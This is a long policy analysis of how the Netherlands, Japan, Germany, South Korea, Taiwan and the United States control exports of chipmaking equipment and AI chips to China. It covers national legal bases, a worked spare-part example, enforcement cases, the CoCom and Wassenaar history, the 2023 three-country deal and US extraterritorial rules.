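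In the January order, the minister also argues that advanced chips can contribute to certain military applications, so uncontrolled exports of the machines that make them affect public security, including international peace and stability. This reasoning fits Article 9. A minister who wanted only to preserve the American lead in AI would find the article harder to use, because its grounds do not include commercial or technological advantage.

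One country's control can spread to the rest of the EU. Under Article 10, a member state can require a licence for an item on another member's published list, if it tells the exporter that the item may threaten public security. The Commission can also amend Annex I, as it did in September 2025, with effect from 15 November. The Netherlands already controlled most of the added items. According to Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025), only two were new to Dutch exporters, and the government knew of no Dutch company that made or exported either.

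Germany and the other member states now have to require licences for these items too. When CSIS published its study, the Commission believed it lacked the legal powers to adopt uniform controls for the whole EU. The September update doesn't give the Commission power over licences, but it shows that the EU can add advanced chipmaking equipment to the common list.

German law also allows national controls on other grounds, including to protect essential security interests and to prevent disturbances to foreign relations. In July 2024 Germany used its Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance to add controls on equipment for wafer inspection and dry etching, among other items. Officials told CSIS they wanted to align Germany with existing American controls.

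Japan controls exports under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949, which covers goods in Article 48 and technology in Article 25. Under Article 48, the government can require a licence if it considers that exports of an item would obstruct "the maintenance of international peace and security". It used this power for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in 2023. In September 2024 it added certain electron microscopes and technology for an advanced kind of transistor, and in January 2025 it proposed adding 21 more items.

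Until recently, Article 19 of South Korea's Foreign Trade Act let the trade ministry control items only in accordance with the international export control regimes. An amendment of August 2024 added "equivalent multilateral export control cooperation" as another basis, which could include an arrangement among a few allies. South Korea can probably now copy a Dutch or Japanese control, but the wording still suggests that it needs partners, so a purely national control would be harder to justify.

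Taiwan controls "strategic high-tech commodities" under Article 13 of its Foreign Trade Act. It belongs to none of the international export control regimes but copies their lists, mostly through the EU's list. It also treats China as a "restricted region" for 12 categories of wafer-making equipment.

### Why most allied laws do not name China

Yasutoshi Nishimura, then Japan's trade minister, said in March 2023 that the new export controls did not target any particular country. His Dutch counterpart, Liesje Schreinemacher, called Dutch policy "country-neutral" a month later. Both governments had just negotiated with Washington about China, so China was probably the target even though the rules were formally neutral.

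Export controls that don't name a target country have practical advantages. Allied export laws grew out of international regimes that avoid singling out states, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's founding document expressly rules out doing so. German officials told CSIS that EU restrictions on one country have to take the form of sanctions. Sanctions need unanimous approval from the member states, so a single government that wanted good relations with Beijing could block them. The Netherlands can issue a country-neutral order by itself.

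A neutral rule is also easier to defend at the World Trade Organization, where China filed a complaint against the American chip controls in December 2022. And it gives an ally's companies a little protection from China's laws against "discriminatory" measures.

Officials can still treat China differently when they decide on licences. Schreinemacher said the Netherlands considers the destination, the buyer and the intended use of each product. Under Japan's 2023 equipment controls, exporters can use simplified licences for shipments to 42 trusted countries and regions, but need individual approval for shipments to China. German officials told CSIS that allies are effectively exempt from Germany's national controls.

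CSIS thinks the allies should adopt restrictions specific to China anyway. In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from selling processors to four Chinese organisations working on a supercomputer used for nuclear weapons research. The Chinese military could still get advanced chips through shell companies, and a 2022 CSET study found that American companies had designed most of those it bought. CSIS expects allied controls to fail the same way unless they cover all of China.

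This history is a good argument against relying on lists of named buyers. It is a weaker argument against the Dutch and Japanese lists of machines, which already require a licence for every buyer in China. A shell company must still apply, and it gets the machine only if officials believe its application. Neither country has a published presumption of denial, but either could adopt one as licensing policy without rewriting its list. Naming China would make more difference for unlisted parts, because allied governments have no general rule against supplying them to advanced Chinese factories.

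### A spare part and an engineer's visit

Suppose an older ASML immersion DUV machine breaks down at an SMIC factory that makes 7-nanometre chips. The factory needs a replacement part and an engineer to install it.

**United States.** If the part comes from Cymer, ASML's American laser maker, it needs a licence because it would be used in advanced chipmaking, even if it appears on no control list. SMIC's place on the Entity List is a separate reason to require a licence. Under the services control, an American company would also need a licence to send an engineer. But since October 2023 that control has exempted Americans who work for companies based in the Netherlands and certain other allied countries, so an American employed by ASML could make the visit without a licence.

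**The Netherlands.** Whether a Dutch part needs a licence depends first on the machine. The Dutch order does not use the word "immersion". It sets a limit on the smallest feature the machine can print, calculated as

smallest feature = wavelength × 0.25 ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. For a DUV machine with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, the result is 193 × 0.25 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nanometres, which is below the order's limit of 45. Without water under the lens, the aperture cannot exceed 1, and the result cannot fall below about 48. The formula therefore covers immersion machines but not the older dry ones.

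The order also classifies machines by how accurately they place one pattern on top of another. Machines with an error of more than 1.5 but no more than 2.4 nanometres are on the Dutch national list. Machines more accurate than that moved to the EU list in November 2025. ASML's NXT:1980i, the older model that Chinese factories rushed to buy, is on the Dutch list.

ASML needs a Dutch licence to export a part it specially designed for a listed machine, because the order published in the Staatscourant in November 2025 covers such parts and accessories. The Netherlands issued the order on public security grounds under Article 9. An ordinary pump or cable that fits many machines needs no licence unless it is on another list or the government has reason to suspect it will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military purposes. The order also covers equipment designed to raise the number of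 wafers a listed machine processes per hour by at least 1%, so ASML cannot avoid the control by calling an upgrade a repair.

ASML would apply to Dutch Customs for an export license. The application form from the Belastingdienst (the Dutch tax authority) also lets a company file a trial application to find out how officials view a sale before committing to it.

The engineer's visit is more complicated because Dutch law treats technical assistance separately from transfers of software or technology (Dutch Customs, *Strategic services*, 2025). Repairing the machine is technical assistance, which needs a licence under EU rules only if it supports weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. SMIC's commercial production does not normally fall into either category.

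If the engineer brings a controlled repair manual or sends diagnostic software to the factory, that transfer may need its own licence. The Dutch order covers technology needed for the "use" of a listed machine, and the EU's definition of use includes maintenance and repair. EU rules exempt the minimum know-how needed to maintain goods that are uncontrolled or that a government has authorised for export. It is unclear whether this exemption covers a machine that ASML shipped before the Netherlands required a licence, because the machine is now controlled but no government authorised its export.

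The Dutch controls on parts and know-how would not stop a local ASML engineer who already knows how to do the repair from visiting the factory, because nothing would cross a border. Officials have more control over the supply of parts. CSIS cites a report that the Dutch government declined to renew ASML's licence to service machines and provide spare parts in China. This suggests that at least some of ASML's maintenance there needed a licence, even though the Netherlands had no general ban on servicing.

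**Germany.** Zeiss does not need a licence under the Dutch order to send an optical part to ASML in the Netherlands, because the order does not apply to transfers within the EU (Baker McKenzie, 2023). The order would not apply if Zeiss shipped the part directly from Germany to SMIC either. Zeiss would need a licence for that shipment only if the part were on the EU list or Germany's own list, or if Zeiss received an individual notice. None of the German additions that CSIS describes concerns lithography, so Germany might have to send Zeiss a notice under Article 10 to control a part for an older machine. Bloomberg reported in March 2024 that the United States had asked Germany to block Zeiss's shipments of optical components to China and that Germany was reluctant. The same EU rules on technical assistance apply to visits by German and Dutch engineers.

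Japan's Gigaphoton can ship a laser for the machine directly to China, but it needs a licence under Article 48 if the laser matches an item on Japan's control list. Japan does not require a licence just because the laser is for a Dutch-controlled machine. For a Nikon immersion machine, a listed part would also need approval under Article 48, and controlled know-how would need it under Article 25. Japan's services control would cover the engineer's hands-on work only if that work supported weapons of mass destruction.

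A South Korean company selling a part for an older immersion lithography machine would need an export licence if the part was on the national control list or might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. As of March 2025, South Korea had not listed advanced chipmaking equipment beyond what the international regimes cover, so many of these parts would probably need no licence. An engineer could also make an ordinary repair visit. But the engineer's company would need government approval under South Korea's industrial technology law to export any of 76 "national core technologies".

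**Taiwan.** A Taiwanese supplier needs permission to sell the part to SMIC because SMIC is on Taiwan's entity list. If the part falls within one of the 12 equipment categories, the supplier also needs permission because the part is going to China. Taiwan's trade law does not cover the engineer's work, but an engineer who works on national core technologies must pass a government review before travelling to China.

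Even a strict travel rule cannot stop all technical help. The Taiwanese research institute DSET found in 2024 that Taiwanese engineers were working remotely for the Chinese company Bitmain to help it design controlled AI chips.

### What the Netherlands and Japan can do outside Wassenaar

The Dutch and Japanese governments can unilaterally control items outside the Wassenaar lists, although CSIS's 2026 commentary on the MATCH Act, *New Momentum, Old Problems*, claims they cannot. The title of the original Dutch order, Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), states that it introduces a licence requirement for equipment not named in Annex I. The 23 types of equipment that Japan controlled were also outside the international lists. CSIS itself has published English translations of both countries' rules, including *Updated Dutch Export Controls on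 Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*.

The claim would have been closer to the truth for South Korea before August 2024. It also has a reasonable point about the MATCH Act, which calls for more than additions to a list. The Netherlands and Germany have no equivalent of the Entity List, so they would need EU sanctions or new legislation to restrict ordinary exports to CXMT by name. No ally has a meaningful equivalent of the Foreign Direct Product Rule either.

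Services are harder to classify. CSIS's study argues that EU governments could restrict support for advanced Chinese factories by interpreting their existing WMD rules as broadly as Washington does. Allied officials told CSIS that after Russia invaded Ukraine, they used existing laws to impose restrictions they had previously thought would require new laws. But a company could challenge such a broad reading in court, with a good argument that repairing a machine that makes phone processors has little to do with nuclear weapons. A clear new law would be harder to challenge but would take longer to pass.

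The Dutch government can lawfully add equipment to its control list, and the process can be quick. It announced its 2023 controls on 8 March, published them on 30 June and put them into force on 1 September, according to its *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). The 177 days from announcement to entry into force exceeded the MATCH Act's deadline. However, the government published an extension of the controls on 6 September 2024 and applied it the next day. The January 2025 order gave companies 76 days to prepare.

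Most of the delay in 2023 therefore came from negotiation, drafting and the government's wish to give companies notice. A government could act on most machines within 150 days if it wanted to.

The Dutch government's main objection in 2026 is political, since its present rules already allow it to ban exports of older immersion machines to China by refusing every licence. It does not want to, and an American deadline makes agreeing to a ban more embarrassing. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told MPs on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026).

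### How Japanese firms got round Japan's controls in 2019

A legally sound export control can still fail if it applies only at the border. Until July 2019, Japanese companies could ship fluorinated polyimide, hydrogen fluoride and photoresist to South Korea under licences that covered repeated exports. South Korean companies needed these materials to make chips and displays. That month, Japan began requiring individual licences for these exports. It also removed South Korea from its list of trusted trading partners.

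*The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, a World Bank study of February 2023, found, according to CSIS, that Japanese firms moved production of the controlled chemicals to their subsidiaries in South Korea. This was legal because a chemical made at a Japanese-owned plant in South Korea is not exported from Japan, so its sale to Samsung needs no Japanese export licence.

CSIS reports the result without the study's method or the quantities involved, so it is hard to tell how much of the lost trade the subsidiaries replaced. The result doesn't necessarily conflict with Kazuto Suzuki's account, in which Japanese exports fell and South Korea built up its own production. Moving a Japanese factory and opening a South Korean one would both reduce shipments from Japan, so export figures alone cannot distinguish them. The difference matters to Japan because if its companies move production,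 they keep the customer, while Japan loses the jobs and much of its control. If South Korean companies take over, Japan loses the customer as well.

Moving production to South Korea was probably easiest for companies that already had plants and trained staff there. The 2019 controls also covered the relevant manufacturing technology, so a company starting from nothing would have had to send controlled know-how into the country.

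Japan could have closed this route by requiring licences for chemicals made abroad with Japanese technology. The American Foreign Direct Product Rule works this way, and CSIS recommends that allies develop equivalents. Allies that did so would face the objection they make to the American rule, since a Japanese official would decide what a factory in South Korea could sell to its neighbour.

ASML would need years to build a complete second production line for its lithography machines outside the Netherlands, and it would need a licence to move its know-how there. Parts production is easier to move. A Dutch export control does not apply to a component that a supplier makes in Malaysia and ships straight to China, unless the supplier needs controlled Dutch software or know-how to make it. Many allies make parts for the same machine, so each of them would need compatible rules.

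### Staff, penalties and recent cases

The United States also spends more on enforcement. CSIS puts the BIS budget at $222.4 million for fiscal year 2024, almost twice what Germany planned to spend on its export control office, BAFA, in 2025. The gap may be even larger, because BAFA also administers energy subsidies.

BIS is nevertheless overstretched. Its licensing workload has roughly doubled since 2012, while its budget for that work has barely risen after inflation. In March 2024 Alan Estevez, who then ran the bureau, said its staff relied on computer systems from 2006 and 2008. The bureau has since lost many experienced staff, including people who had negotiated controls with allies, according to CSIS's 2026 commentary. In February 2025 the US Justice Department disbanded a unit that prosecuted companies for evading sanctions and export controls.

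In the EU, 27 national governments enforce export controls. In the Netherlands, customs handles applications and the foreign ministry decides on policy. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) told the television programme Nieuwsuur that companies can export strategic goods to China's defence industry only with a licence. For other goods, officials themselves have to discover a suspicious buyer or use, without an Entity List to alert the exporter.

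Maximum penalties differ less among allies than enforcement budgets do. American law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction, and prison sentences of up to 20 years for deliberate violations. Japan and South Korea allow fines of up to five times the value of the goods for the most serious offences. For a company that earns a profit of 50% on an illegal sale and risks a fine of twice the sale's value, the expected fine exceeds the profit only if the chance of being caught is above 25% (0.5 ÷ 2). With a fine of five times the value, the threshold falls to 10%. A country with few investigators can partly compensate with higher fines, but only if its courts impose them.

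American penalties vary widely. Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 for selling hard drives to Huawei. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over equipment it had sent to SMIC through its South Korean subsidiary. GlobalFoundries, which had reported itself, paid only $500,000 in 2024, about 3% of the value of the wafers it had shipped to a company on the Entity List. CSIS cites this fine as evidence that penalties are too low, but a regulator with few investigators has good reason to reward companies that report themselves.

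Japan's best-known breach of Cold War export controls led to lasting reform. In 1987 American intelligence discovered that Toshiba Machine had sold the Soviet Union milling machines for making submarine propellers. Under pressure from Washington and other allies, Japan rewrote much of its export law and set up a centre to help companies comply.

In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian engineer, formerly of ASML and NXP, to three years in prison for passing chip technology to Russia. He had broken EU sanctions, which forbid technical help to Russia much more broadly than export law restricts help to China. If the buyer had been Chinese, prosecutors would have had to show that the technology was on a control list or served a prohibited use.

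In Taiwan, the most serious known leak involved TSMC. TechInsights found in October 2024 that a Huawei AI processor contained silicon made by TSMC, which had officially stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. The chips had apparently reached Huawei through Sophgo, a Chinese design company that had ordered them from TSMC. The US Commerce Department opened an investigation. Taiwan added Huawei to its own export control list eight months later, but this does not solve the problem of customers hiding who the chips are for.

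## Consensus regimes and the 2023 deal between three countries

Most allies can restrict exports of a machine under their own law, but the control achieves much less if other supplier countries do not adopt it too. Western governments set up their first standing body to coordinate export controls in 1949, a few months after the first Soviet nuclear test.

### CoCom and its leaks

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, started work in Paris in early 1950. It was based on an informal agreement among governments, not a treaty. Its members, who eventually numbered 17, kept common lists of nuclear items, weapons and "industrial" goods with military uses, such as computers and chips. Each government wrote the lists into its own law and issued its own licences.

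For sensitive goods on CoCom's list, however, a company needed more than its own government's approval to sell to the Soviet bloc. The government had to ask CoCom for an exception, and any other member could block the sale.

CoCom had about 14 staff in the 1980s and no power to inspect or fine anyone, so it relied on what exporters told their governments. Between 1982 and 1984 the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union eight computer-controlled milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms maker, supplied the control computers. CoCom's rules banned machines this capable, so the exporters described them to Japanese officials as a simpler model. A man who had worked on the deal wrote to CoCom about it in late 1985, but the Japanese government accepted the companies' denials. The sale became a scandal in 1987, after Washington presented its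 own evidence. Congress later banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years.

American officials blamed the machines for quieter Soviet submarines. They probably exaggerated, because the submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived. But the case exposed a real weakness, and Toshiba Machine was not the only offender. Norwegian police investigating Kongsberg found that the French company Forest-Liné had also sold advanced milling machines.

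The Soviet Union also used front companies and neutral countries. Its agents routed one American computer through South Africa, West Germany and Sweden before the authorities intervened. The CIA estimated in 1982 that Soviet intelligence obtained about 70% of the Western technology that mattered to the Soviet military. China now uses shell companies in a similar way to buy chips.

### Was agreement really easier in the Cold War?

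CoCom's members had some advantages that today's allies lack. They faced one military opponent, and most traded little with it. In the early years they also depended on American aid. The Battle Act of 1951 threatened to end "all military, economic, or financial assistance" to countries that let controlled goods reach the Soviet bloc, according to a Just Security article in favor of a similar threat today.

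Historians doubt that the alliance was ever so united. No president cut off a country's aid under the Battle Act, so the threat to do so may have mattered less than the law's wording suggests. Britain and other European members wanted to restrict only goods of direct military value, while many American officials wanted to weaken the whole Soviet economy. The members shortened their lists considerably in 1954. By the 1970s the United States was asking for more exceptions than any other member, which made its criticism of the Europeans less convincing.

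The closest precedent for the present dispute is CoCom's treatment of China. From 1952 its members applied a longer list of restricted goods to China than to the Soviet Union. Britain wanted more Chinese trade and dropped the extra restrictions in 1957, and most other members followed despite American objections. Even at the height of the Cold War, the United States could not hold its allies to stricter controls on China once they thought the cost too high.

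### How Wassenaar changes its lists

CoCom closed on 31 March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began operating in 1996 and now has 42 member states. Russia was a founding member, and China has never joined. Under its founding text, the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states".

Unlike its predecessor, CoCom, the Wassenaar Arrangement gives members no veto over each other's exports. Each member decides for itself whether to approve an export. But changes to the common control lists require consensus, so any member can block a new control.

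Suppose the Netherlands had asked Wassenaar to control ASML's immersion DUV machines. The list already covered lithography machines that could print features of 45 nanometres or less, but its formula multiplied the wavelength by 0.35, where the later Dutch order used 0.25. For a typical immersion machine, the Wassenaar result was

193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 50 nanometres

The Wassenaar control list covers lithography machines that can resolve features of 45 nanometers or less. It calculates that size by multiplying the wavelength of the light by a factor of 0.35 and dividing by the numerical aperture. For an immersion machine with a wavelength of 193 nanometers and an aperture of 1.35, the result was 50 nanometers, so the list didn't cover it. With a factor of 0.25, the result falls to 36 and the list covers the machine, so the Dutch proposal could have consisted of changing only that factor.

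The proposal would have gone first to the Experts Group, where specialists from the member states argue over technical wording. If they agreed, it would have gone to the plenary, where all 42 members meet to make decisions, normally in December. Russia or any other member could have blocked it at either stage. After approval, each government would still have had to change its own law.

The last step, putting the agreed changes into law, can alone take nearly a year. Wassenaar's members approved their 2025 changes on 3–4 December. The European Commission announced the matching EU update on 14 September 2026, and the Council and Parliament then had two months to object. The update took effect on 20 November, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide by a German export software company. A proposal made in early 2025 would have become EU law after about 21 months, or almost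 three years if the experts had needed a second annual round. At their recent pace, Nvidia's data-centre chips roughly quadruple in speed over almost three years, so a performance limit could be badly out of date before it applied.

### What Wassenaar still achieves

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement still agreed to some updates in 2025, so Just Security's claim that Russia has vetoed updates since 2022 is too strong. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports changes to the controls on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. Members also removed controls on some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. The statement mentions no new control on AI chips or chipmaking equipment.

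The European Commission gives a more careful account of Russia's effect in the explanatory note to its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), writing that the export control regimes made only a limited number of changes in 2024 because Russia's behaviour made agreement difficult. Wassenaar can still maintain its lists, but it has largely stopped adding the technologies that the United States and its allies most want to control. Its next plenary, chaired by South Korea, is due in December 2026.

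Removing Russia from Wassenaar would leave other problems. The remaining members include India, Turkey and South Africa, which have their own relations with China. Members also could not easily use Wassenaar to hold back one country's AI industry, because its founding text commits them not to impede genuine civil trade.

### "Wassenaar minus one"

Since 2023 many Wassenaar members have used their national lists to adopt controls that Russia blocked or would have blocked. People in the field sometimes call this "Wassenaar minus one". The governments agree on the technical wording in private, and each then issues it as its own rule.

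In 2024, outsiders noticed that several countries had published oddly similar restrictions on quantum computers. Spain, Britain and Canada were among those that restricted machines with at least 34 qubits (the quantum equivalent of bits) and low error rates. Officials declined to explain why they chose 34. In September 2024 the United States issued its own version, which also covered some chipmaking equipment, technology for an advanced kind of transistor and 3D printers for metal parts. It waived the new licence requirement for many exports to countries with equivalent controls, which gave other governments a reason to adopt the same rules.

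The EU joined as a whole in 2025, when its member states told the Commission on 23 May that all 27 had accepted commitments to control additional items. According to the University of Liège's European Studies Unit, in *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, these items pose risks on which EU governments could agree unanimously but the regimes could not. EU law lets the Commission update the common list in line with commitments that member states have accepted as members of the regimes. The Commission interprets this to include commitments they have made to one another that Wassenaar has not adopted. An exporter might challenge that interpretation, but no government seems eager to.

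According to AEB, the EU update of November 2026 adds further chipmaking equipment, for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, for EUV lithography and masks, and for cleaning single wafers. The update also covers more advanced computing chips, including some with "one or more digital processing units", The Brussels Times reported in *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The American entry for AI chips uses almost the same phrase.

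Britain has followed a similar course. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) separates changes agreed in the regimes from new controls on chipmaking equipment and advanced computing, which it attributes to Britain's "wider international commitments". The rules were due to take effect on 1 December, according to a later version of the notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

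These controls make the lists more alike, but governments can still reach different decisions about the same sale. Even if Britain and the United States both require a licence for a sale to a Chinese factory, Britain can approve it when the United States would refuse. CoCom's members had to settle such disagreements before the goods left, whereas governments using "Wassenaar minus one" may never discuss them.

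### How the three governments reached their deal

The chipmaking deal of January 2023 involved only the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. Washington had consulted its allies before issuing the October 2022 controls, but it acted without their agreement. CSIS called this a "major diplomatic gamble". Chinese factories were buying equipment as fast as they could, and they would have bought more while Washington waited for its allies.

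The United States could act before its allies for a while because its companies made 11 types of advanced equipment for which China had no foreign substitute. CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace American equipment alone, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

Clete Willems, a trade lawyer and former White House official, told a House committee that the rule had many good elements but needed better coordination before its release. He said Dutch and Japanese companies had at first suggested that the rule would help their business in China (WorldECR's *US must work closer with allies over semiconductor exports rules*). More consultation might have avoided this, but it would also have given Chinese factories more time to stock up.

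President Biden received the Japanese and Dutch prime ministers at the White House in mid-January 2023, and officials from the three countries reached an unpublished agreement in Washington at the end of the month. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", because the three countries still had to work out details. CSIS's sources confirmed two main elements: the Netherlands and Japan would restrict exports of advanced lithography machines and stop their companies from supplying replacements for the American equipment that China could no longer buy.

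The rest emerged as the two governments issued their rules.

| Date | Government | Controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 October 2022 | United States | AI chips, chipmaking equipment and support for advanced factories in China |
| July 2023 | Japan | 23 types of equipment, including lithography, deposition, etching, cleaning and mask inspection |
| 1 September 2023 | Netherlands | Newer immersion DUV machines and some deposition equipment |
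| September 2024 | Japan | Certain electron microscopes and technology for an advanced kind of transistor |
| 7 September 2024 | Netherlands | Older immersion DUV machines |
| April 2025 | Netherlands | Certain measuring and inspection equipment |
| 2025 | Japan | Further items, after a proposal in January to add 21 |

According to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*, the Dutch government told parliament in a March 2023 letter that it aimed to prevent undesirable uses such as weapons, avoid long-term strategic dependencies and maintain Dutch technological leadership. The third aim was closer to American thinking than Dutch ministers usually admitted. It also suited ASML, because a government that wants to preserve its country's technological lead has a reason to protect the company's income.

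The later additions were partly meant to close a gap in the 2023 Dutch rules, which had left out the older immersion machines that Chinese factories then stockpiled. Some of Japan's 2024 additions also appeared on other countries' control lists under "Wassenaar minus one", so by then the three-country deal was merging with a wider effort.

### What the deal left out

Before the rules appeared, CSIS tried to predict them from the countries' products, the American rules and Dutch law. It correctly expected the main cutoff to be immersion DUV, though the Dutch at first controlled only some immersion machines. It also expected the allies to copy the American distinctions between Chinese-owned and foreign-owned factories in China, and between advanced and older production, but their published rules included neither.

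Neither Japan nor the Netherlands published controls equivalent to the American ones on servicing, on named chip companies, or on ordinary parts for advanced factories. The deal also predated the American restrictions on high-bandwidth memory by almost two years.

Neither the Netherlands nor Japan adopted a specific control on supplying China's toolmakers, a gap that Kevin Wolf (2023) pointed out to the Senate a month after the deal in *Advancing National Security and Foreign Policy*. The gap matters because a Japanese valve or a German laser can help a Chinese company build the machine that Tokyo Electron or ASML is not allowed to sell. If the gap remains, the deal will lose value each year even if both countries keep all their promises.

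Germany and South Korea were not part of the 2023 deal either, although CSIS wanted both to join. Germany has since adopted similar controls on some equipment, but South Korea had not done so by March 2025.

### Why three countries could agree

The small number of parties helped. If each member independently accepts a proposal with probability q, the chance that all n accept it is

qⁿ

If each country independently has a 98% chance of agreeing to a control, three countries will all agree 94% of the time, and 42 countries only 43% of the time. In practice, governments influence one another, and one determined opponent matters more than many mildly reluctant governments. Three governments can also bargain more easily than 42, since each knows what the others want.

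The choice of countries mattered at least as much as their number. Dutch and Japanese companies together had more than 99% of the world market for the main kinds of lithography machine in 2019. Once their governments agreed, no fourth country could supply replacements. An agreement on ordinary pumps or valves would have needed many more members to have the same effect.

Secrecy made the deal easier to accept, because the Netherlands and Japan did not have to announce that they had joined an American campaign. China urged the three countries at the World Trade Organization in April 2023 to notify it of their plans, but it had no joint text to criticize. Secrecy also means that outsiders cannot check whether each country has kept its commitments, for example on servicing.

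The deal's narrow scope was probably decisive in securing agreement. ASML said in March 2023 that it did not expect the Dutch measures to affect its financial outlook materially, and its sales to China then rose sharply. The Dutch might well have refused a ban on older immersion machines and servicing, which would have cost much more. The allies accepted the deal partly because it left them much of the Chinese market, which is also why it slowed China less than Washington had hoped.

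The EU's decision of May 2025 supports this explanation and suggests that the number of governments is not the main obstacle. Although 27 governments had to agree, rather than three, most of them have no company that sells the machines in question, so they gave up little. The Netherlands had already accepted most of the burden through its own rules. Mathieu Duchâtel of the Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, predicted in 2023 that the Dutch would try to spread their controls across the EU to reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation. The Dutch have partly succeeded, since the EU list now covers the newer immersion machines.

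### Would a new regime help?

In the same Senate testimony, Wolf called for a new regime among a limited group of countries. An extract, *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed*, argues that this would make controls more effective and less counterproductive. Wolf expanded on his reasoning in *Kevin Wolf Testimony Before the House Foreign Affairs Oversight and Accountability Subcommittee* (2023), explaining that governments created most of the present systems soon after the Cold War, but Washington now also wants to restrict technologies for broader strategic reasons related to China and Russia.

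Just Security proposes a "CoCom 2.0" of the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, which would supplement Wassenaar and start with chipmaking equipment. It argues that common rules would give companies more certainty and remove Washington's reason to apply its own law to their exports. The STRIDE Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April 2026, would direct the State Department to seek common objectives with allies across the chip supply chain.

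A standing group could also align when controls take effect. The Dutch controls took effect almost 11 months after the American ones, and Chinese buyers used the gap. If members agreed on a common starting date, none would have to act first and hope that the others followed. This would help most where governments already want the same control but don't trust one another to adopt it.

A formal standing group would also fit South Korea's amended trade law, which allows controls agreed with partners, better than an unpublished understanding does. It might give the EU a firmer legal basis for its additions than commitments that Wassenaar has never adopted.

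A new regime, however, would be easier for China to identify and punish. It would lose some of the secrecy that made the 2023 deal acceptable, and Taiwan's membership would itself provoke Beijing. If the group decided by consensus, its most reluctant member would determine how strict the controls could be. Majority voting would avoid that, but few governments would let other countries outvote them on national security.

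More meetings also wouldn't change what each country loses by cutting sales. A Dutch government that sees little value in delaying China would raise the same objections in a new forum. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, more than 30 governments introduced similar export controls without first creating a new regime, because they agreed on the threat and most could bear the cost.

Coordinating export controls through the G7 would not require a new organisation, and its leaders already meet every year. But the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan are not members. Although the EU takes part in G7 meetings, the Commission cannot refuse ASML a licence, so an agreement on lithography would need a separate Dutch decision. Canada and Italy would take part in the G7 decision even though they sell few of the relevant machines.

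Replacing Wassenaar would be a mistake. Many countries outside it, including Taiwan, use its lists, which its head of secretariat calls "a global standard" and a public good (Molnár (2026), in *General Debate Statement*). A small group of equipment-making countries could keep those lists as a minimum, set common starting dates for further controls and tell one another which licences they had refused. If Japan knew that the Dutch had just refused a licence for a sale to a Chinese factory, it could at least avoid approving a substitute by accident.

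## US pressure on allies through extraterritorial rules

The United States can also try to control exports of a foreign machine without the agreement of its maker's government, by claiming that American law applies to the machine. Such rules are called extraterritorial because they regulate conduct in another country. The United States has used them against Chinese chip companies since 2020 but has exempted Dutch and Japanese toolmakers from the broadest ones. The MATCH Act would end that exemption for any ally that fails to match American controls by a deadline.

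### How American law reaches a machine made abroad

Suppose a Japanese company builds a $10 million deposition machine and wants to sell it to a factory in China. One of the chips in its controller was made by TSMC in Taiwan from an American design. American officials have two ways to claim jurisdiction over the machine.

The older way is to count its American content under the de minimis rule:

US share = value of controlled American parts ÷ value of the machine

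A part counts toward the American share of a machine's value only if it is of American origin and would itself need a licence to go to China. If a $10 million machine has $600,000 of such parts, the share is 6%, well below the usual threshold of 25%. A chip made in Taiwan probably adds nothing to the share, because it is normally a Taiwanese product even if an American designed it. American law did not cover the Dutch EUV machine that Washington wanted to stop in 2018, because its American share was also below the threshold.

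The Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) applies based on how a product was made, regardless of the value of its American parts. Whether the version for chipmaking equipment applies depends on four questions.

| Question | The machine in the example |
| --- | --- |
| Is it one of the specified types of equipment? | Yes, it deposits films for advanced chips |
| Does it have the required link to American technology? | Yes, TSMC made one of its chips with American tools |
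| Is it going to China or another country under a US arms embargo? | Yes |
| Does the country it is leaving have an exemption? | Japan does, so it needs no US licence. South Korea doesn't, so the same machine shipped from there would need one |

A machine can have the link in the second row if its maker used specified American technology or software, or if important equipment in the maker's factory was made with such technology. A machine also has the link if it contains a chip from a factory that uses such equipment. Nearly every modern chip factory has tools from Applied Materials, Lam or KLA, so nearly any machine with electronic controls has the link, even if none of its parts is American.

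ChinaTalk lists the penalties for foreign companies that break the rules as fines, seizure of assets and loss of access to American technology. Losing access is usually the most serious penalty for a chip company. When the United States extended the FDPR to chips made for Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, one of its largest customers, within months. Taiwan's government did not put Huawei on its own entity list until 2025.

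### The exemptions of December 2024

On 2 December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a version of the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) for chipmaking equipment. A second version covered a wider range of equipment for certain companies on the Entity List that help China make advanced chips. BIS also cut the threshold for American content from 25% to zero for some equipment that contained an American-made chip.

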